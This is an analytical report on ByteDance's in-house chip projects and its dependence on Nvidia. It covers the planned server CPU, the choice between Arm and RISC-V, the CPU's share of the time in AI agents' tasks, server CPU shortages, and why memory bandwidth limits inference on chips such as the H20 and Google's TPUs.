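# ByteDance's in-house chips and its dependence on Nvidia

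## What TechRadar reported, and which chip it meant

ByteDance is a Beijing technology company that owns the video app TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. It also runs a cloud computing business, Volcano Engine, and develops AI models, including Seedance, which generates video, and the models behind Doubao, a popular chatbot. All of this requires very large data centres. ByteDance has long filled them with processors from American suppliers, and for several years it has also been designing its own chips.

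On 7 July 2026, the technology site TechRadar published *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (Udinmwen, 2026). The article presented the new chip as a way out of dependence on Nvidia, the dominant supplier of the processors that train and run AI models. Its web address refers more specifically to an AI accelerator to rival Nvidia within months.

The body of the article, however, describes a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor that every server has. Udinmwen took the story from the South China Morning Post. *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026) had reported there on 29 June that ByteDance wanted to finish designing a new in-house CPU by early 2027 at the latest and to mass-produce it in the second half of that year. "Within months" is therefore accurate for finishing the design, but not for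 having a chip that ByteDance could use. The design stage ends with the tape-out, when the designer sends the finished design to a foundry, a company such as TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea that manufactures chips for other firms. Samples are then made and tested, and mass production follows only if they work.

### CPUs, GPUs and accelerators

A CPU runs a program's instructions on relatively few powerful cores. It works well for code that branches, waits for data or calls other programs, so it runs operating systems, databases and websites and assigns work to the other chips in the server. Nvidia's Vera CPU, launched in 2026, has 88 cores, according to NVIDIA (2026).

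A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of much simpler arithmetic units, which perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the same ability is useful for AI because most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns each takes about 69 billion multiplications. This work suits a GPU far better than a CPU because a chip can compute any of the roughly 17 million entries in the result without waiting for the others.

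An AI accelerator is any chip built to do this arithmetic quickly. GPUs are the most common kind. The main alternative is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), which engineers design for one customer or one kind of work. An ASIC is less flexible but is meant to cost less per unit of work. Powerful accelerators usually sit next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

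Accelerators are used for training and inference. Training computes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from data. Inference runs the trained model to produce an answer, an image or a video. Every question to Doubao and every clip from Seedance requires inference, so the amount of inference grows with the number of users.

The division of labour between CPU and accelerator is easier to see in AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps and call software tools between them. Suppose a user asks an agent to find an error in a company's accounts. The model, running on an accelerator, writes a short program to check the sums. A CPU runs the program in an isolated environment and returns the output, which the model uses to generate its next step. A long task may repeat this loop hundreds of times. Chen says the industry is reassessing the CPU because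 of this shift from pure matrix arithmetic towards coordinating tasks.

### Why it matters which chip ByteDance is building

The two chips do complementary work, so a new CPU does not remove the need for GPUs. Even if ByteDance put its own CPU into every server it owns, it would still need a supply of accelerators to generate Doubao's answers. It might get more out of each one, since NVIDIA argues that a faster CPU reduces the time accelerators spend idle.

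Intel and AMD are the companies that would lose orders. ByteDance relies mainly on them for its server CPUs, according to 鲍's *字节跳动亮出算力底牌，自研CPU定档2027年量产，AI基础设施迎“自主可控”拐点*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Next Web's *ByteDance is building its own CPUs on Arm and RISC-V*, which summarises an earlier Reuters story, also links the project to the two suppliers' rising prices. Nvidia's large business with ByteDance has been in GPUs. Liu, in *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*, cites three people with direct knowledge of the purchases who said ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company.

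ByteDance's CPU does compete with one Nvidia product, the Vera CPU, which Nvidia sells on its own as well as alongside its GPUs. Nvidia lists ByteDance among the cloud companies that plan to deploy Vera. According to Reuters' *Nvidia begins Vera CPU sales pitch to Chinese clients* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis expects a single Vera to cost well over $20,000 before discounts, and Nvidia expects $20 billion of revenue from the chip, across all its customers, by the end of its fiscal year in January 2027. A successful ByteDance CPU could take some of those sales. But in June 2026 Nvidia was only beginning to invite orders from Chinese clients, who planned to start with tests in data centres abroad. ByteDance did not answer Reuters' questions. So even if TechRadar's headline about freedom from Nvidia is read generously, as referring to Vera, ByteDance did not yet depend on that chip.

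Tom's Hardware also ran the projects together. Its article on the CPU discusses a memory technology that might spare ByteDance from buying HBM, which is a concern for accelerators. TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (October 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, refers in its opening sentence to "custom data-center chips", which could be CPUs or accelerators. Whether a story about "ByteDance's chip" is news about Nvidia depends on which chip it describes.

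### The four kinds of chip

鲍 reports that ByteDance's chip programme has four product lines and more than a thousand staff, including over 500 on AI chips and about 200 on the CPU.

| Chip | What it does | Whose product it could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Server CPU | Runs ordinary software, coordinates the server's other chips and executes the tools that AI agents call | Server CPUs from Intel and AMD; potentially Nvidia's Vera |
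| AI accelerator (reported code name SeedChip) | Does the arithmetic of AI models, chiefly for inference | Nvidia's GPUs, where ByteDance uses them for inference |
| Video processing unit (VPU) | Compresses and decompresses video | No single product; it takes over work from general-purpose CPUs and GPUs |
| Data processing unit (DPU) | Handles a server's networking, storage and security so that the CPU does not have to | Nvidia's BlueField DPUs and similar cards |

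The video chip follows from ByteDance's business, because a video service has to convert each upload into formats that suit different screens and connections. When Meta (2023) presented its own video ASIC, it explained that CPUs and GPUs can both do this, but that dedicated hardware gives a company serving billions of people more computing power and efficiency. ByteDance came to the same view, and in August 2023 Volcano Engine released a chip that handles only video encoding and decoding. Lv (2023) reports in *ByteDance's Volcano Engine to Open Source Multimedia Processing Framework* that the chip outperforms a general-purpose CPU at that work.

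The DPU is older, with development of Volcano Engine's own board beginning in early 2020. According to Pandaily's *ByteDance Opens Server Products Based on DPU Board for External Businesses*, Volcano Engine launched a first generation in 2021 and by July 2022 was offering outside customers a cloud server built around it. Those servers also used Intel and AMD processors. Nvidia sells DPUs too, including BlueField-4, which Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* describes as a chip that speeds up networking, security and storage. So the DPU, like the CPU, could replace a purchase from Nvidia, though a peripheral one.

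Only the accelerator is relevant to the purchases that make ByteDance dependent on Nvidia, and the press had linked it to that dependence well before 2026. In 2024, Ma and Liu reported in The Information (*ByteDance Steps Up AI Chip Efforts*) that ByteDance had designed two chips for production at TSMC, which could reduce its need for expensive Nvidia chips to develop and run AI models. TechRadar's headline would have suited that project much better.

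### How well founded the reports are

Almost everything known about the CPU comes from two original reports, one from Reuters on 28 May 2026 and Chen's a month later. Each relies on three unnamed sources, and the two newsrooms may have spoken to some of the same people. Most of the other coverage, including TechRadar's, repeats one or both reports, so the number of articles doesn't show how many sources there are.

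The two accounts do not fully agree on how far along the work is. According to the summary in TechSoda's *ByteDance傳推進自研CPU與高通AI晶片合作,擴大AI基礎設施布局*, Reuters' sources said it was at an early stage, but one of Chen's sources said ByteDance had been using an early version since late 2025. Both can be right if ByteDance is testing a first version while still designing its successor, which would fit Chen's description of the new chip as "next-generation".

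The more precise claims also have fewer sources. All three of Chen's sources supported the timetable, but only one mentioned the version already in use, and only one said that the tape-out might come sooner. The same pattern appears in Reuters' February 2026 story on SeedChip, *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* (Mo, Potkin and Pan, 2026). Two people told Reuters about the chip and the talks with Samsung. One of them and a third person gave the production target for 2026, and only one source gave the larger figure that ByteDance hoped to reach later. It seems reasonable to believe that both projects exist but to treat the dates and volumes as uncertain.

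Some secondary coverage is unreliable. Tom's Hardware doubts that ByteDance has chip design teams, which is hard to reconcile with the headcount on Wallstreetcn or with later news. TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (November 2026) named Shi Yunfeng as the head of the AI chip and DPU teams and relayed a report that Shi was leaving. That report is also second-hand, but a named manager is easier to check than an anonymous source.

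Udinmwen wrote that ByteDance "has never publicly commented" on its chip work. This is wrong. Chen's wording was narrower, namely that the company had never publicly disclosed progress in the area, and even that holds only for the CPU. ByteDance has discussed its other chips on several occasions:

- In July 2022 a spokesperson told CNBC that ByteDance was exploring its own designs because it could not find suppliers that met its requirements, in the passage that Slashdot's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Explores Self-Designed Chips* quotes. The company was then advertising dozens of semiconductor jobs on its website, as Pan, in *TikTok owner ByteDance opens 31 chip design jobs*, noted.
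- On 20 July 2022 Yang Zhenyuan, the vice president in charge of Volcano Engine and the data centres, told a conference that the company was working on chips for video and for speeding up inference. Pandaily's *ByteDance Has Initiated at Least Four Chip Projects* adds Yang's assurance that the chips were for ByteDance's own use and not for sale.
- In September 2024 ByteDance denied The Information's report about the two chips for TSMC. The statement that Feng, in *ByteDance denies reported plan to make self-designed chips*, quotes nonetheless confirmed that the company had semiconductor projects, "in the early stage" and aimed at cutting the cost of recommendations and advertising.
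- In February 2026 a spokesperson told Reuters that the information about the in-house chip project was inaccurate, and did not elaborate.

The last of these bears most directly on Nvidia, and it is difficult to interpret. Mo and colleagues made several separate claims, about the chip, the talks with Samsung, the delivery of samples and the production volumes. An error in any one would make the information "inaccurate" in some sense. The spokesperson did not deny that the chip existed. The 2024 denial is a useful comparison, because the company rejected a specific plan and acknowledged the wider effort in the same statement. The response to Reuters is a reason for more caution about the details, but only a weak reason to doubt the project.

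ByteDance has since become slightly more open about the hardware it uses, though not about its own chip designs. In early December 2026 its AI research group, Seed, disclosed that it had pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese-made chips, according to 吕 (2026), in *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度*. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The article does not name the chips' maker.

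ByteDance has kept silent about the CPU. Neither it nor Arm, the British firm whose technology is one candidate for the design, responded to the Reuters report in May, and 鲍 found no public response to the details that followed in June. The closest thing to an official position dates from the conference in July 2022, where, according to Pandaily, Yang said that ByteDance had not developed general-purpose chips such as CPUs and GPUs.

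## The server CPU that ByteDance is designing

ByteDance probably began work on a CPU between July 2022, when Yang said it had developed no general-purpose chips, and late 2025, when one of Chen's sources says an early version was already in use inside the company.

One source in Mo and Potkin's Reuters story of 28 May said that ByteDance wanted the CPU for its own servers and internal operations, as it prepared a large launch of agent products, including its Coze platform for building AI agents. The company was working on two designs in parallel, one using technology from Arm, which the Japanese group SoftBank controls, and the other using RISC-V, an open standard. Mo and Potkin call this a common hedge, since it lets a company test both options before it pays for a large manufacturing run. ByteDance had also approached outside partners for help with the design and with securing foundry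 capacity. Chen names the American chip company Qualcomm as one of them.

Chen's timetable calls for a final design by early 2027 and mass production later that year, which leaves little time to choose an instruction set. Writing a day after Chen, 鲍 described ByteDance as still deciding between Arm and RISC-V. A team normally makes that choice long before it finishes a design, because the processor's core and most of the testing depend on it. So ByteDance may have chosen already, or it may be taking both designs close to completion. 鲍 may also have been repeating what Reuters reported in May.

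The schedule is also tight, and mass production in the second half of 2027, as planned, looks more like the best case than the likely one. 鲍 cites industry analysts who say mass production usually begins 18 to 24 months after a design is final. At that pace, a design finished in January 2027 would reach mass production between July 2028 and January 2029, about a year late. ByteDance's earlier chips give some reason to expect a faster result. 鲍 says that several of them worked at the first manufacturing attempt, and that the early CPU carried part of the load in some data centres and did better than expected, though the claims about the CPU come third-hand, through other Chinese media. But ByteDance's AI accelerator performed below expectations after reaching tape-out in 2026, according to a LatePost report relayed by TechNode.

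No outlet appears to have reported a tape-out of the CPU by early December 2026. The later news is about a processor that ByteDance buys from Arm. Arm traditionally sold designs for others to build on, but in March 2026 it unveiled a finished chip, the AGI CPU. In June it announced ByteDance as a customer, according to Reuters' *Arm Holdings CEO says US would have difficulty banning AI CPU chip*. Volcano Engine said in September that it was preparing its next generation of cloud services for this chip, beginning with sandboxes, which are isolated environments where agents run programs. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Volcano Engine to bring Arm AGI CPU-powered agentic sandboxes to market* (2026) describes the sandboxes as planned, while 彭 (2026), in *云计算战场，x86阵营失守？*, wrote that the first were already on the market.

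### Arm or RISC-V

An instruction set is the list of basic operations that a processor can carry out, with a binary code for each. Typical instructions add two numbers, fetch a value from memory, or jump to another part of the program if a result is zero. Programmers usually write in a language such as C or Go, and a compiler translates the program into the codes of one particular instruction set.

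Server CPUs from Intel and AMD share an instruction set called x86, so the same compiled program runs on both. It will not run directly on an Arm or RISC-V chip. Developers have to recompile and test it, after replacing or adapting any component that exists only for x86. Intel and AMD do not ordinarily license x86 to other designers, so ByteDance has to do this work whether it picks Arm or RISC-V. 彭 notes that databases, analysis tools and business systems all need to be adapted this way. The largest cloud companies have the staff and money for it, but smaller ones often do not.

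The two options differ first in licensing. Arm charges for the use of its instruction set, which it owns, but it also licenses finished parts of a processor. The latest such package, Neoverse CSS N4, is a configurable design with up to 128 cores on one piece of silicon, according to TechNode. Starting from such a package avoids much of the hardest engineering, which would matter to a CPU team of about 200 people. RISC-V, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, is an instruction set that anyone can use for free. ByteDance would still have to design the cores that execute the instructions, adapt an open-source core or license one from a specialist, which would reduce the saving.

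Arm is well ahead of RISC-V in server software. Amazon's Graviton, Google's Axion and Microsoft's Cobalt are all Arm CPUs in production, and their owners have spent years getting common server programs to run well on them. RISC-V has sold mostly in small embedded devices. Huxiu's *英伟达Vera CPU即将进入中国客户下单系统* (2026), which is openly enthusiastic about RISC-V, reports rapid progress on the hardware. It says engineers treat 15 points per gigahertz on the SPEC processor benchmark as the entry level for high-performance computing. The best Chinese open-source core has reached 14.78, and at least five commercial suppliers have passed 15. These scores describe a single core at a fixed clock speed, but a server also needs many cores that can share memory without slowing each other down. Nvidia's Vera has 88 cores, while one Chinese supplier has delivered a 40-core server processor. An earlier chip,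 RiVAI's Lingyu, has 32 general-purpose cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s push for chip independence continues with its first RISC-V server CPU*.

Even Huxiu lists fragmentation among RISC-V's unsolved problems. The standard allows manufacturers to add private instructions, and a program that uses one manufacturer's additions will not run on another's chip. A common profile called RVA23 is meant to prevent this. RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, also urges companies to build support directly into Linux and the main compilers instead of maintaining private patches. Fragmentation would be less of a problem for ByteDance than for a company that sells chips, because ByteDance controls the software for its own services. It would matter more if Volcano Engine rented the CPU to customers who brought their own programs.

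RISC-V is attractive because no company can withdraw it. Arm is based in Britain and has a Japanese owner, and a government could restrict its licences to Chinese firms. The Next Web notes that Chinese policymakers have endorsed RISC-V for this reason. A RISC-V design would free ByteDance from one foreign supplier, but it would still need an advanced foundry, as an Arm design would, and that dependence is more important.

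A production date in 2027 favours Arm. So does Volcano Engine's work on Arm's AGI CPU, because software adapted for that chip should run on an in-house Arm chip with few changes. RISC-V makes more sense for a second, later design, or as insurance in case Arm's technology becomes unavailable.

### What the CPU does in an agent's task

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a test in a payment program fails.

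1. A CPU receives the request, checks the user's permissions and starts a sandbox containing a copy of the program.
2. The CPU assembles the model's input from the request, the earlier conversation and a list of available tools. It then splits this text into tokens, the numbered fragments that the model works with, and passes them to an accelerator.
3. The accelerator runs the model, which produces a command, such as one that runs the failing test.
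4. A CPU reads the command, checks that the agent may use it and runs it in the sandbox. This may take a fraction of a second for a file search, or several minutes for a large set of tests.
5. The CPU adds the output to the conversation and returns to step 2. When the model produces an answer instead of a command, the CPU sends it to the user and closes the sandbox.

Only step 3 needs an accelerator, but the steps around it can be slow. *AgentCgroup*, a February 2026 study of coding agents, found that starting the sandbox and the agent took 31–48% of the time from request to result, running tools took 13–24%, and the model itself took 40–45%.

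### How much time agents spend on the CPU

Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, timed five kinds of agent on two machines. The first had a 64-core Intel server CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU. The second had Nvidia's 72-core Grace CPU and a faster GPU, the H200. They ran each workload five times and recorded how the total time divided between the model and the tools. In four of the five, a tool running on the CPU took a large share:

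| Agent's task | Work on the CPU | Share of time, first machine | Share of time, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a document collection | Searching 115 GB of documents | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
| Chemistry, large molecules | Calculating the molecules' shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Answering questions from the web | Summarising web pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Programming | Running commands and Python programs | 25–38% | Up to 65% |

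The fifth agent solved arithmetic problems with an online calculator, and the model took 88% of the time on the first machine and 77% on the second. In the programming task, the faster GPU finished the model's part sooner, so the CPU's part made up a larger share of the total time. The two machines also have different CPUs, so the GPU may not account for the whole change.

Some choices in the experiment increase the CPU's share. Raj and colleagues summarised web pages with a conventional program on the CPU, but a commercial service might use a second language model on a GPU. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger models would generally take longer on each step. Two of the five authors, including Kundu, work for Intel, which sells CPUs.

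Another result is more relevant to a company with many users. When Raj and colleagues doubled the number of simultaneous requests from 64 to 128, the average time to summarise a page roughly doubled on both machines, while the model's time hardly changed. The CPUs, with 64 and 72 cores, had no spare capacity, so the expensive GPUs had to wait for work.

Studies disagree about how large the CPU's share usually is. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined ten applications and found that work outside the language model took most of the time. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) put tools' share at 13–48%. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the model took 71–98% of the running time across all its tests. The differences come partly from the tasks and partly from the speed of the model.

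Agents also spend some of their tool time waiting rather than computing. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) separated tools that run locally from calls to remote services. Local tools took 62% of the time when agents searched document collections, 39% in coding and only 10.5% in web search, where agents mostly waited for other companies' servers. Average CPU use was 86% in document search, 22% in coding and 14% in web search. A faster CPU does little to shorten the wait for a website. ByteDance has not published such figures for Doubao or Coze, so outsiders can't easily estimate how much it would benefit from a better CPU.

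### An invented example

In a hypothetical 60-second task, the model takes 24 seconds and the tools take 36. An accelerator twice as fast would cut the whole task to 48 seconds by halving the model's part, and even an infinitely fast one would leave the 36 seconds of tool work. A CPU twice as fast would help more in this case, cutting the tools' part to 18 seconds and the whole task to 42.

The result depends on how the task's time is split between the model and the CPU. If the model takes 71% of the time, the lowest share reported in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*, it accounts for about 43 of the 60 seconds. Doubling the accelerator's speed then cuts the task to about 39 seconds, while doubling the CPU's speed cuts it only to about 51.

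The example also assumes that all 36 seconds shrink in proportion to the CPU's speed, which overstates the benefit of a faster CPU. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this on an Intel desktop processor. They recorded a model's responses to 39 programming and command-line tasks and replayed them so that every run made the same tool calls. Raising the clock speed of the main cores from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz, an increase of 120%, improved the median time for the CPU's part of a task by a factor of only 1.15 with one agent and 1.34 with eight agents at once. Applied to the invented task, those factors give about 55 and 51 seconds, so the faster accelerator saves more time after all. A new server chip can improve in ways other than clock speed, but the experiment is a good reason not to expect agents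 to speed up in proportion to a CPU's specifications.

For ByteDance, the number of CPUs may matter more than the speed of each, because faster accelerators increase the demand for CPUs. Consider an accelerator that handles one request at a time and switches to another user's task whenever an agent is busy with tools. If each task takes 24 seconds of model time, it can serve 150 tasks an hour. At 36 seconds of tool time each, those tasks need 1.5 hours of tool time in total, so an average of 1.5 sandboxes must be running at once. An accelerator twice as fast can serve 300 tasks an hour, but only with three sandboxes. Real accelerators handle many requests together, which multiplies both the tasks served and the sandboxes needed.

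Cloud companies seem to be planning for this. Before agents became common, 彭 writes, a data centre could have as many as eight GPUs for each CPU. Ami Badani, Arm's chief marketing officer, told 彭 to expect a ratio close to one to one. A shift toward more CPUs per GPU is plausible, though Arm profits from that forecast and one CPU per GPU may prove too many.

### Prices and shortages

The same demand has raised CPU prices and delayed deliveries. In February 2026 Intel warned Chinese customers that they could wait up to six months for some server CPUs, and its server prices in China had generally risen by more than 10%, according to RTÉ's *Intel, AMD notify customers in China of lengthy waits for CPUs*. AMD's waits were shorter, at eight to ten weeks for some products, according to Evertiq's *Chinese customers face long waits for US-made server CPUs* (2026). Intel later said first-quarter demand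 was so strong that it had sold even chips it had previously written off.

Two of Mo and Potkin's sources said that by May the two suppliers were charging 10% to 35% more than a quarter earlier, and that this had led ByteDance to speed up its own project. A 10% rise every quarter would add 46% to a price over a year, and a 35% rise would more than triple it, so the upper figure probably describes particular products or a single bad quarter. AsiaOne's *Intel, AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese clients* (2026) cites a source who said in July that the prices of some CPUs in China had risen by more than 40% since January. That is roughly 15% to 20% a quarter, within the range Reuters had reported.

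Chinese customers have responded by signing longer contracts. Most cover about a year and fix the quantity but not the price, according to AsiaOne, whose sources did not name the buyers. Such contracts protect a company from running out of CPUs but not from further price rises. With its own CPU, ByteDance could pay a foundry directly and keep the margin that Intel and AMD now earn, though it would have to cover the cost of designing the chip. Having a working alternative could also strengthen its position in negotiations with suppliers.

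An in-house CPU would not end the shortage, because production of advanced chips is also a bottleneck. Reuters reported that Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, met the head of TSMC in June when Arm needed wafers for the AGI CPU. ByteDance would compete for similar capacity, which is presumably why it wants partners who can help secure it. Memory is scarce too. In November, *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the memory shortage had tripled the cost of CPU servers with large amounts of memory, and ByteDance would have to buy that memory whoever designed the processor. Until at least the second half of 2027, it will also have to keep buying most of its CPUs from the companies whose prices it wants to avoid.

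## How a custom inference chip can compete with a GPU

A GPU can do many kinds of work, from physics simulations to training AI models. ByteDance does not need all of that in a chip that only runs finished models, so its designers can leave out the features the chip would never use and spend the money on improving the part that limits its speed. For a chatbot, that part is often the memory rather than the arithmetic units.

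### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the prompt together. It fetches a block of parameters from memory and applies it to every token, so it uses each fetched block 1,000 times for a 1,000-token prompt. The memory can easily supply parameters fast enough, so the speed of the arithmetic units determines how long prefill takes.

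In the second phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip can't compute them all together. For every new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again, and if it is serving a single user, it uses each parameter only once per read. The arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data. In Alibaba's Qwen3 model, decode needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill, according to *FengHuang* (2025).

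The usual remedy is batching, in which the chip reads the parameters once and uses them to compute the next token for several users. Total output then rises with the number of users until the arithmetic units are fully used.

This division has exceptions. *SPAD* (2025) found that prefill depends more on memory when the prompt is very short (around 64 tokens) or very long, and that arithmetic can limit decode when batches are large.

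### A worked example with Nvidia's H20

The H20 is a GPU that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. It has 96 GB of high-bandwidth memory, which delivers 4 terabytes per second, and it can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. These figures come from *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026), an analysis by an engineer at the Chinese insurer Taikang. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), by ByteDance's own researchers, has a table that agrees closely. It lists 4,096 gigabytes per second and 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, each of which takes twice as much work as an 8-bit operation.

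Suppose the H20 runs a 20-billion-parameter model that stores each parameter in 8 bits (one byte) and is dense, meaning it uses every parameter for every token.

- **Memory:** each decoding step reads 20 GB. At 4,000 GB per second this takes 5 milliseconds, so the chip can make at most 200 steps a second.
- **Arithmetic:** each token needs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 40 billion operations. At 296 trillion operations per second, the chip can compute at most 7,400 tokens a second.

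A single user therefore gets up to 200 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units are busy less than 3% of the time. Ten users together get 2,000 tokens from the same 200 steps. At 37 users the total reaches 7,400 and the limit shifts from memory to arithmetic. With more users, the total stops growing and each user's answer slows down.

*Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) gives the general rule. A step takes at least the larger of two times: the bytes to be read divided by the bandwidth, and 2 × parameters × users divided by the chip's arithmetic speed. For a dense model, the crossover of 37 users doesn't depend on the model's size, because doubling the parameters doubles both times.

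The same calculation for other chips shows how unusual the H20 is. The table uses Liu's figures for the H100 and Ali and colleagues' figures for the B200. The figures for Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), come from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026).

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Maximum steps per second | Users at the crossover |
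|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 4.0 | 296 | 200 | 37 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3.35 | 1,979 | 168 | 295 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8 | 4,500 | 400 | 281 |
| Google Ironwood | 7.37 | 4,614 | 369 | 313 |

The H100 can do almost seven times as much arithmetic as the H20, but its slower memory makes it slower for a single user. Before the H20 went on sale, SemiAnalysis reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models.

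ByteDance's researchers, Zhu and colleagues, list the H800, a version of the H100 for China, at 2.9 times the price of an H20. For the same money, the H20 provides 3.4 times as much memory bandwidth and the H800 provides 2.3 times as much arithmetic. A chip meant mainly for decode can therefore compete without matching Nvidia's best arithmetic, but it needs memory about as fast as Nvidia's. Nvidia's newer Rubin GPU raises that target. Ali and colleagues put its bandwidth at more than 20 terabytes per second, enough for about 1,000 steps a second in the example.

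Weak arithmetic slows prefill. A prompt of 8,000 tokens would take the H20 at least 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.16 seconds for an H100. The delay is smaller for shorter prompts. In the production data that Zhu and colleagues tested with, the median prompt had 571 tokens and the median answer had 159. At those lengths, the H20 in the example would spend about 0.08 seconds on prefill and 0.8 seconds on decode. Operators can also run the two phases on different chips, as ByteDance's MegaScale-Infer does, so a custom chip could handle only the phase that suits it.

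### What the example leaves out

Real chips fall short of their listed speeds. When Liu tested H20s, they reached 81% of their listed bandwidth and 89% of their listed peak 8-bit speed. At those rates, the example gives 162 steps a second and a crossover at about 41 users.

A larger omission is the key-value (KV) cache, where the chip stores intermediate results for every token so far to avoid recomputing them. Ali and colleagues calculate that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B needs about 160 kilobytes of cache per token at 8 bits. The 20-billion-parameter model might need half that. An 8,000-token conversation would then have a 0.64 GB cache, which the chip must read at every step along with the parameters.

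Batching does not help here because each user has a separate cache. With 37 users, the chip would read about 44 GB per step, more than twice the size of the model, and total output would fall from 7,400 to about 3,400 tokens a second. Adding users would not make arithmetic the limit either. The H20's memory would be full at about 118 users, and each step would then take 24 milliseconds for reading but only about 16 milliseconds for the parameters' arithmetic. In long conversations, memory bandwidth therefore limits even the H20.

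Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their parameters into groups, called experts, and use only a few experts for each token. Different users' tokens need different experts, so a chip serving many users at once still has to read most of the model. Liu examined a model with 671 billion parameters, in which each token uses 8 of 256 experts per layer. A batch of 64 users would use about 87% of the experts. The chip would perform only about 11 operations per byte it read, but an H20 needs 74 to keep its arithmetic units busy.

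Zhu and colleagues dealt with this by splitting decode itself between two kinds of GPU. They ran the part of the model that reads the KV cache on H20s and the experts on L40S GPUs, which provide low-cost arithmetic. They also combined requests from many H20s so that each expert processed a larger batch. This setup produced up to 1.86 times as many tokens per unit of cost as existing systems. ByteDance therefore already has software that runs different parts of a model on different chips, and a custom accelerator could take over one of those parts.

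The example also ignores the time chips spend exchanging data when a model is too big for one chip. But speculative decoding can exceed the limit of one token per user per step. A small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in a single pass, using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise go unused.

### The GPU

An Nvidia H100 NVL contains 132 processors, each with four units for multiplying small blocks of numbers, according to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026). Each processor has its own registers and 228 kilobytes of fast shared memory, and all 132 share a 60-megabyte cache. A program splits its work into thousands of threads. When one group is waiting for data, the processor switches to another that is ready.

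A GPU copes well with new kinds of program because its hardware schedules work while the program runs. But this scheduling, along with moving numbers between registers, shared memory and arithmetic units, takes a great deal of circuitry and energy. The hardware also suits decode poorly, because the H100's main instruction for multiplying 16-bit matrices always works on 64 rows, and a small batch leaves some of them empty.

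### The TPU's grid of multipliers

Google designed the TPU around a systolic array, a grid of simple units that each multiply two numbers, add the result to a running total and pass the total to the next unit. In recent TPUs each grid has 256 rows and 256 columns, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*. The chip loads parameters into the grid and then streams the data through it, without storing the running totals in memory along the way.

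A two-by-two grid is enough to show the process. Suppose a tiny model has four parameters, with 5 and 6 in the top row and 7 and 8 in the bottom row. User A supplies the numbers 1 and 2, and user B supplies 3 and 4. The correct results for A are 1×5 + 2×7 = 19 and 1×6 + 2×8 = 22. For B they are 3×5 + 4×7 = 43 and 3×6 + 4×8 = 50.

Each parameter stays in its unit. A user's first number enters the top row from the left, and the second enters the bottom row one step later. Inputs move right and totals move down.

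| Step | Top left (5) | Top right (6) | Bottom left (7) | Bottom right (8) | Finished results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle | none |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 2×7 + 5 = 19 | idle | A: 19 |
| 3 | idle | 3×6 = 18 | 4×7 + 15 = 43 | 2×8 + 6 = 22 | A: 22, B: 43 |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 4×8 + 18 = 50 | B: 50 |

In step 2, for example, the bottom-left unit multiplies A's second number by 7 and adds the 5 that has just come from above. The delay between the rows makes A's number and the 5 arrive together. The Chip Letter's *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit* stresses this timing, which removes the need to store and fetch intermediate results.

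In the table, the units are idle for half of the 16 available slots because the grid takes time to fill and empty. With 100 users, they would be idle only about 2% of the time. A large grid is therefore very efficient for big, regular multiplications but wasteful for small or irregular ones. It also doesn't reduce the time needed to load the parameters from memory, so the calculation for the H20 applies to a TPU too.

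Google has responded by making separate chips for training and inference. In January 2026, Ma and Patterson, who both worked at Google, wrote in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that no GPU or TPU had been designed solely for running language models. Later that year, Google presented the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. According to Tom's Hardware, the 8i has 20% less peak arithmetic throughput than the 8t, but 32% more memory bandwidth and three times as much on-chip memory. Google writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that it chose the amount of on-chip memory to suit the KV caches of reasoning models.

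Even so, the 8i is much less specialised than one might expect of an inference chip from the H20's figures. With parameters stored in 4 bits, its limit would shift from memory to arithmetic at about 290 users, compared with about 480 for the 8t. Google probably also wants the 8i to handle prefill and large batches.

### Groq's language processing unit

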